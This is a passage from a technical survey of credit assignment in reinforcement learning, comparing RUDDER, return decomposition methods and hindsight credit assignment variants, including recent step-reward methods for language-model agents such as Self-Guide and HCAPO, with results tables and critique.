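Potential-based reward shaping is an older way to add intermediate rewards without changing the best policy. A designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a measure of how promising each state is, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step. These additions also cancel over an episode.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original reward at the end, so the agent still has to propagate it to earlier steps. This objection does not hold when the potential is perfect. In the choice-and-wait task, let Φ equal V during the episode and zero after it. Shaping then adds 0.3 for a left turn and −0.8 at the end, which turns a final reward of 1 into 0.2. RUDDER gives the same rewards, plus a constant 0.5 for the forced move. The paper's appendix treats shaping as a special case of redistribution. The practical question is how well each method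 works while its predictions are still poor.

### Results on artificial tasks

The researchers built three tasks, each designed to expose a weakness of one rival method. They ran 100 trials at each delay and counted the episodes each method needed to learn a good policy.

In Grid World, an agent that reaches a bomb has a 50% chance of a reward of 1,000 at the end. Each move toward the bomb gives a small negative reward and each move away gives a small positive one, so TD must propagate the late reward back accurately to outweigh these immediate rewards. RUDDER learned faster than every other method tested at all delays. However, the main text describes a learned redistribution and the appendix describes runs that used the optimal one, so this result is weak evidence for the LSTM.

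In The Choice, the first action puts the agent on one of two tracks. The agent then drifts at random between "charged" and "neutral" states, and the number of charged visits changes the final reward. These changes average out, leaving a bonus for the better first action. The mean numbers of episodes were:

| Delay | RUDDER | Monte Carlo | Q-learning with traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,520 | 10,921 | 66,141 |
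| 20 | 3,814 | 22,911 | 171,572 |
| 35 | 3,850 | 50,464 | 383,422 |

RUDDER's learning time hardly grew. The LSTM can account for each charged visit at the step where it happens, which keeps the noise from these visits out of the value of the first action.

In the Trace-Back task, moving up and then right gives a reward of −50 immediately and +150 at the end. Any other opening gives +50 immediately, and later moves make no difference. The reward-shaping methods in the comparison used potentials computed from the LSTM's predictions. With a delay of 20, RUDDER needed about 1,100 episodes, the best shaping method 35,852, and Q-learning with eligibility traces 186,874. The paper left out Monte Carlo methods, which it acknowledges solve this task very quickly.

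Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe RUDDER as exponentially faster, but the times in their tables grow more slowly than exponentially with the delay. In The Choice, Q-learning's time rose by a factor of 1.74 when the delay went from 10 to 15, but by only 1.25 when it went from 30 to 35. If the growth were exponential, the two factors would be equal. In Trace-Back, the time grew roughly with the square of the delay.

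The comparison also depends on the traces. The researchers set λ to 0.9, so a trace retains only 2.5% of its strength after 35 steps. Their version of Q-learning also erased its traces whenever it explored an action other than the current best one. A higher λ might have narrowed the gap, but it would also have added noise.

### Results on Atari games

For the Atari tests, the researchers compared PPO with and without RUDDER on 52 games. They changed the baseline to keep the relative sizes of rewards instead of only their signs, and to use RUDDER's exploration strategy, which tries long stretches of varied but safe actions. The LSTM read sequences of about 500 steps and trained more often on those it had predicted badly. The agent gave the redistributed reward less weight when the LSTM's predictions were inaccurate.

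RUDDER learned faster on 32 games and scored higher at the end on 29. If the two methods were equally good, each would win 26 games on average, with a standard deviation of 3.6, so 29 wins are little evidence of a general benefit. The case is stronger for four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The final scores were:

| Game | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 56.3 | 192 |
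| Solaris | 616 | 1,827 |
| Venture | 820 | 1,350 |
| Seaquest | 1,616 | 4,770 |

In Bowling, the points arrive only at the end of a turn lasting more than 200 frames, and the LSTM moved them to the actions that steered the ball toward the pins. The Solaris gain is partly due to a decline in the baseline, which had averaged 1,393 over all of training. Each result is an average over only three random seeds.

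RUDDER also scored much lower than PPO on some games, finishing with 23,367 against 102,916 in Gopher and 15,068 against 32,383 in Hero. The researchers traced the Hero result to spurious rewards, which arise when the LSTM's prediction changes for no good reason. They also warn that RUDDER may not help when rewards arrive promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time, and that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences.

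### Later ways to divide a return

RUDDER learns to predict the return and derives the reward for each step from those predictions. Some later methods learn the step rewards directly. Yonathan Efroni, Nadav Merlis and Shie Mannor fit a reward for each state and action by least squares, so that the rewards in an episode add up to its return. But many ways of dividing the return can fit equally well. In the choice-and-wait task, the waits that follow a left turn occur only after left turns, so a model can get every total right while crediting the second wait instead of the turn, which leaves the reward delayed.

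IRCR, by Tanmay Gangwani and colleagues, gives every step the normalised return of its episode and relies on averages over many episodes, much as GRPO does with tokens. It does not learn how to divide the return among steps. Randomised return decomposition (RRD), by Zhizhou Ren and colleagues, fits the return using a random sample of each episode's steps, which makes long episodes easier to handle.

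*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diaster, a method between these and RUDDER. It cuts each episode at a random point and trains a recurrent network to score the two parts so that their scores add up to the return. As in RUDDER, the reward for a step is the increase in the score when that step is added to the ones before it. A second network then averages these rewards over the different histories that lead to the same state, which makes them Markov again, so standard algorithms can use them. If the scores fit well, the resulting Q-values differ from the original ones by roughly an amount that depends only on the state.

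Lin and colleagues compared the methods on seven simulated robot tasks, with five random seeds each. They withheld all rewards until the end of episodes of up to 1,000 steps. Diaster clearly beat RUDDER on all seven tasks. It also needed less experience than IRCR and RRD on most of them, but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup. In a separate test on four tasks, one or five cuts per episode worked best. Diaster performed poorly with no cuts, when the network only predicted the return, and with a cut at every step, when the method reduced to step-by-step decomposition.

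These tasks suit RUDDER less well than those in its original paper. In most of them the hidden reward comes largely from moving forward, so nearly every step contributes a little and there may be no single decisive event for the LSTM to store. The results show that RUDDER's advantage does not extend to every task with delayed reward, but the experiments did not include tasks like Bowling.

### Step rewards for language models

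An agent built on a language model often receives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure after many steps. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent ways to turn that outcome into rewards for individual steps. Cui and colleagues derive these rewards from the model's attempts and their outcomes, without labels for individual steps. Liu and colleagues learn them from preferences between whole episodes.

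Wang and colleagues' own method, Self-Guide, adds to the outcome reward instead of dividing it among the steps. Before each action, the model writes a short assessment of its progress, which earns 0.1 if positive, 0 if neutral and −0.1 if negative. This changes the episode's total reward, so RUDDER's guarantee does not apply. An agent that failed after 20 steps with positive assessments would collect 2, while one that succeeded with neutral assessments would collect 1.

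To limit this risk, the researchers use the assessments only as guidance for the first 40 training steps. They then phase in the extra reward over ten steps, keep it at full strength for twenty and phase it out over the last ten. Self-Guide adds together the rewards for an episode's steps, and GRPO then gives the whole episode a single advantage, so no step gets separate credit. The extra reward can distinguish a promising failed episode from a hopeless one, but not a good action from a bad one within the same episode.

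With a 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO alone succeeded on 86.7% of ALFWorld tasks. Writing assessments raised this to 91.4%, and rewarding them raised it to 96.9%. In WebShop, the figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so most of the gain came from writing the assessments. The reward helped a 1.7-billion-parameter model more in WebShop. Its success rate rose from 32.0% to 49.2% with assessments, and to 56.3% when they were also rewarded.

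## Hindsight credit assignment: judging actions by the outcome

Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind proposed hindsight credit assignment (HCA) in a 2019 paper of the same name. HCA starts from an outcome that has occurred and estimates how likely it is that the agent took a particular action earlier. RUDDER's network, by contrast, processes an episode forward and predicts how it will end.

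### Four complaints about earlier methods

"Hindsight Credit Assignment" lists four problems with existing methods. The first two are that Monte Carlo returns are noisy and that bootstrapping causes errors when the state leaves out something important.

The third complaint is that eligibility traces assign credit by recency. In the choice-and-wait task, the trace is strongest for the second wait, which had no effect on the reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues accept that recency is a reasonable guide to cause and effect, but they think learning could improve on it.

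Finally, an agent learns from an episode only about the actions it took, so after turning left it learns nothing about turning right. *Towards Causal Credit Assignment* (2022) also argues that learning could be more efficient if the agent updated every possible action according to how much it would have contributed to the outcome.

### Reversing the question

HCA uses a hindsight distribution, which gives the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given a later outcome. The state-conditional version, h(a|s,s′), conditions on the agent being in state s′ a certain number of steps later. The return-conditional version, h(a|s,G), conditions on the return from s being G.

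Bayes' rule connects the state-conditional version to the policy:

h(a|s,s′) / π(a|s) = P(s′|s,a) / P(s′|s)

The right-hand side shows how much more likely the later state is after action a than under the policy's usual mix of actions. Q(s,a) is a sum of later rewards weighted by P(s′|s,a), so the ratio can replace that probability. For any action that the policy sometimes takes, this gives

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a|s,sₖ) / π(a|s)) rₖ]

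Here E is an average over episodes that follow the policy from state s, whichever action they begin with. One episode can therefore update the estimates for all actions. Subtracting V(s) gives the advantage:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) − r(s) + E[Σₖ γᵏ (h(a|s,sₖ) / π(a|s) − 1) rₖ]

where r(s) is the policy's average immediate reward in s.

Suppose each episode of the choice-and-wait task ends in a final state that shows only whether the reward arrived. Half of all episodes earn the reward, and 80% of those began with a left turn, so the hindsight probability of left after a reward is 0.8. Dividing this by the policy's probability of turning left, 0.5, gives a ratio of 1.6. Multiplying the ratio by the probability of reward, also 0.5, gives Q(left) = 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same calculation gives Q(right) = 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.

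The return-conditional version uses the ratio the other way up and averages only over episodes that begin with action a:

Q(s,a) − V(s) = E[(1 − π(a|s) / h(a|s,G)) G]

A rewarded left turn gets a credit of 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375, and an unrewarded one gets zero because G is zero. Since 80% of left turns earn the reward, the average credit for a left turn is 0.3, which is its true advantage. A rewarded right turn gets 1 − 0.5/0.2 = −1.5. Only one right turn in five is rewarded, so the average credit for a right turn is −0.3.

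Hindsight credit assignment gives no credit to an action that doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the agent could press a useless button during the first wait and did so half the time. Knowing the outcome would not change the probability of a press, so the ratio would be 1 and the credit would be zero in every episode. A Monte Carlo method with a baseline would give a press after a left turn a credit of +0.2 or −0.8, depending on the outcome, and the credit would be zero only on average.

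The return formula requires that the action being credited can lead to every return the policy can produce. For example, if left always earned 1 and right always earned 0, left turns would get the correct credit of 0.5, but right turns would get 0 instead of −0.5.

### Learning the hindsight distribution

The agent learns the hindsight distribution by ordinary classification. The classifier receives a state and a later state or return, and learns to predict which action the agent took in the first state. Every episode supplies labelled examples. The task can be easier than modelling the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. However, the correct predictions change whenever the policy does.

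The state-conditional algorithm also learns a value function and a model of immediate rewards. The return-conditional algorithm needs neither, but it updates only the action that the agent took. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that both versions give the correct policy gradient on average. These proofs assume an exact hindsight distribution, so errors in the classifier can bias the updates.

### Three diagnostic tasks

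The researchers compared both versions with an actor-critic method on three small tasks, averaging over 100 runs in each case. In the shortcut task, the agent at each state in a chain can either jump straight to the goal or move to the next state. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. State-conditional HCA switched to the shortcut faster than the actor-critic. When a fixed policy rarely took the shortcut, HCA also estimated the shortcut's advantage more accurately, because it could learn about the shortcut from episodes in which the agent didn't take it.

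In the delayed-effect task, the first choice determines whether the episode ends in a reward or a penalty, but the states in between look the same either way. An actor-critic that bootstrapped from those states failed, while state-conditional HCA learned the task. According to the paper's appendix, an exact hindsight distribution would have been uninformative in those states, but the classifier estimating it learned faster than the policy, and the mismatch pushed the policy toward the better action.

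Monte Carlo returns also worked despite the hidden state, until the researchers added noise to the intermediate rewards. State-conditional HCA was the most robust to this noise. Return-conditional HCA did about as poorly as the Monte Carlo baseline, because the noise changed the returns that its classifier took as input.

The ambiguous bandit has no delay. Each of two actions usually leads to its own state but sometimes to the other action's state, and the two states give noisy rewards averaging 1 and 2. Both versions of HCA beat the policy-gradient baseline when the agent could see the state. When the agent could not see the state, the state-conditional version failed because it had nothing useful to condition on, but the return-conditional version still beat the baseline.

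### From small tasks to Atari

In *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues applied state-conditional HCA to Atari games with neural networks. A direct implementation barely learned, because the policy could not improve until the classifier had learned something useful. Negative returns could also ruin the policy, because before the classifier has learned to use the outcome, they push the policy toward whichever action the classifier assigns the lowest probability.

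The researchers made three changes. They started the classifier from the policy's probabilities, so it learned only a correction to them. They replaced the raw rewards with TD errors. In some games, they also capped each hindsight probability at three times the policy's probability.

In tests on 32 games, with three runs per game, HCA did better than A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on 10 games, about the same on 8 and worse on 12. It did not learn at all on the other 2. One success was Carnival, a shooting gallery game, where HCA learned to hit a hard-to-reach windmill while A2C shot at easier targets instead.

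The classifier mostly credited actions taken shortly before a reward, since actions with long-term consequences are rare in these games. On StarGunner, an actor-critic that cut off credit after five steps did just as well, so recency is a better guide in many Atari games than the third complaint implies. But on BeamRider, none of the four fixed cut-offs tested matched the learned credit.

The classifier also showed a weakness in BeamRider. Three steps before a hit, it credited every action that kept the player's ship still, although these actions did not cause the hit. The later state included the ship's position, and the classifier could not separate this from the exploding target, the only part that mattered.

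### When the later state reveals the action

In *Would I have gotten that reward?* (2023), Meulemans, Schug and colleagues showed that this weakness can remove the benefit of HCA entirely. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, the later state determines exactly which actions the agent took, and state-conditional HCA makes the same updates as REINFORCE, the basic Monte Carlo policy gradient without a baseline.

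This happens in the choice-and-wait task if the classifier is given the second waiting state, which shows the direction of the turn. After a left turn, the hindsight probability of left is 1, so the ratio is 2 for left and 0 for right, and the episode no longer provides any information about turning right. Good decisions often require a detailed state, but that detail makes credit assignment noisier.

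Counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA) modifies HCA to condition on the reward itself, or on learned features of the object that produced it, instead of on the future state. One test used a track where the agent can pick up a key, then collects apples of varying value, and finally uses the key to reach a treasure. The state records whether the agent has the key, so HCA also gives the key decision credit or blame for the apples, even though the key doesn't affect their value.

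With the door 100 steps from the key, both versions of HCA barely beat REINFORCE, even with exact hindsight probabilities. COCOA conditioned on rewards did as well as a method given the exact Q-values, and it beat the other methods when all had to learn their estimates. Its performance dropped when an apple could give the same reward as the treasure, but the version with learned features still distinguished the two. Conditioning on rewards does not help if every state has a unique reward, because the reward then reveals the actions too. Meulemans and colleagues also found that return-conditional HCA is biased in many environments.

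### Separating skill from luck

Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used hindsight to improve the baseline. Their method, CCA, learns a summary of later events that helps predict the return but contains no information about the action. Subtracting the expected return given this summary removes some of the luck from the return. If the summary is independent of the action, the gradient is unbiased and the advantage estimate has no more variance than with an ordinary baseline.

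Suppose a random number between 0 and 1 decides the reward in the choice-and-wait task. Left wins if the number is below 0.8, and right wins if it is below 0.2. If the agent later observes 0.1, either turn would have won, so the baseline is 1 and the turn gets no credit. If it observes 0.5, only left would have won, so the baseline is 0.5 and a left turn gets +0.5. Left turns get this credit 60% of the time and zero otherwise, which averages 0.3.

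The table compares single policy-gradient steps at the choice point, measured in the log-odds of left before multiplication by α. It assumes exact probabilities and values. Every method's average step is 0.15, but the noise differs:

| Method | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| REINFORCE, or HCA given a state that shows the direction | 0.32 |
| Return-conditional HCA | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo with a baseline of 0.5 | 0.20 |
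| HCA or COCOA given only the reward | 0.15 |
| CCA, if the agent later sees the random number | 0.12 |

Mesnard and colleagues tested CCA on a grid version of the key task, in which each episode's apples were worth either 1 or 10. CCA beat both versions of HCA and an ordinary actor-critic. When all apples were worth 1, the actor-critic solved the task and CCA matched it, but both versions of HCA struggled even to collect apples. CCA showed a weakness in a bandit task with very little noise, where some information about the action leaked into the summary, so the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance.

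Two papers from 2026 continue in this direction. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* divides credit among steps using a causal model and Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* uses simple frequency counts in small tasks and gives each step either credit or none.

### Unstable ratios

Return-conditional HCA divides by a learned probability, so a small probability can produce a very large ratio. In *Hindsight-DICE*, Velu, Vaidyanath and Arumugam (2023) reported that the ratio π/h ranged from 0.006 to 4.019 at one grid-world position where the agent could step left into fire or right onto a diamond. PPO was unstable when it used these ratios directly. Clipping them to between 0 and 1 made learning steadier but slow.

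H-DICE trains a separate network to estimate the ratio without dividing one learned probability by another. With all rewards delayed to the end of the episode, it beat PPO and both simpler forms of HCA in two grid worlds, a lunar-landing task and two simulated robot tasks. On two other robot tasks, it did about as well as PPO and clipped HCA. Each result is an average over three seeds.

The drawback of this stability is that H-DICE's ratios could not exceed 1 in the main experiments, so an action could not get negative credit for a positive return. In the choice-and-wait task, a rewarded right turn should have a ratio of 2.5 and a credit of −1.5, but a limit of 1 changes that credit to zero. In the grid world, the direct ratios for a return of −100 were 0.006 for the step into the fire and 4.019 for the step onto the diamond, while H-DICE gave both steps a ratio of 0.139. Its better results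 therefore do not show that its credit was more accurate.

Velu and colleagues also expect H-DICE to struggle when every return is 0 or 1, because the classifier then has little variety to learn from. Tasks for language-model agents often have this kind of reward.

### Language models as judges of their own steps

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the trained classifier with the language model. Its method, HCAPO, adds the successful outcome to the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. This step takes one more pass over the existing episode, without generating new text, and accounts for about 8.3% of the training time.

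HCAPO divides each action's score by the average score in the episode and clips the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. It multiplies this ratio by the discounted return, standardises the product across the group and adds it to the GRPO advantage. In successful episodes, it sets any negative hindsight term to zero so that the term cannot penalise a useful step.

HCA's original guarantees no longer hold after these changes, because HCA requires the probability of an action among the agent's actual episodes with a given outcome, and HCAPO uses the model's response to a prompt instead. Zhang also points out that knowing the outcome is not enough to separate luck from an action's real contribution.

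The denominator is also a problem, because HCAPO averages the hindsight probabilities of different actions within one episode. Tan and colleagues justify this by noting that the policy's probability equals the average hindsight probability over all possible outcomes, but that average is for a single action. In a rewarded left-turn episode of the choice-and-wait task, the exact hindsight probabilities are 1 for the forced move, 0.8 for the turn and 1 for each wait. Dividing by the policy's probabilities gives ratios of 1, 1.6, 1 and 1. Dividing by the episode average of 0.95 gives 1.05, 0.84, 1.05 and 1.05, so the turn, which is the only real decision, gets the least credit. HCAPO also rescales the probabilities, which narrows these differences but keeps their order. In failed episodes, the ratio is multiplied by a return of zero, so the product is zero at every step and doesn't show which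 step caused the failure.

HCAPO nevertheless performed well. With a 7-billion-parameter model and three seeds, the success rates were:

| Method | WebShop | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.1% | 77.6% |
| GiGPO | 72.8% | 90.8% |
| HCAPO | 73.8% | 91.4% |

HCAPO outperformed GRPO by 7.7 percentage points on WebShop and 13.8 on ALFWorld. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised the ALFWorld result to 96.9%. On WebShop, the HCAPO agent also learned to finish in about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 for GRPO.

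These gains are not clear evidence that hindsight itself helps. GiGPO, which compares steps taken from the same state and uses no hindsight, came within about one point of HCAPO's main results. Tan and colleagues also took the GRPO figures from earlier papers instead of running GRPO themselves. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, HCAPO's result on ALFWorld was only about one point above what the GACA paper reported for episode-level credit alone.

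Part of HCAPO's gain may also come from its discount factor of 0.95, which favours short episodes and actions close to the end. Eight steps of delay reduce an action's credit by about a third, as much as going from the highest to the lowest ratio HCAPO allows. Recency can therefore matter more than the hindsight judgement. When Tan and colleagues increased the weight of the whole hindsight term from 0 to 1, success on ALFWorld with the smaller model rose steadily from 72.8% to 87.0%, but this test did not separate the effects of the ratio and the discount.
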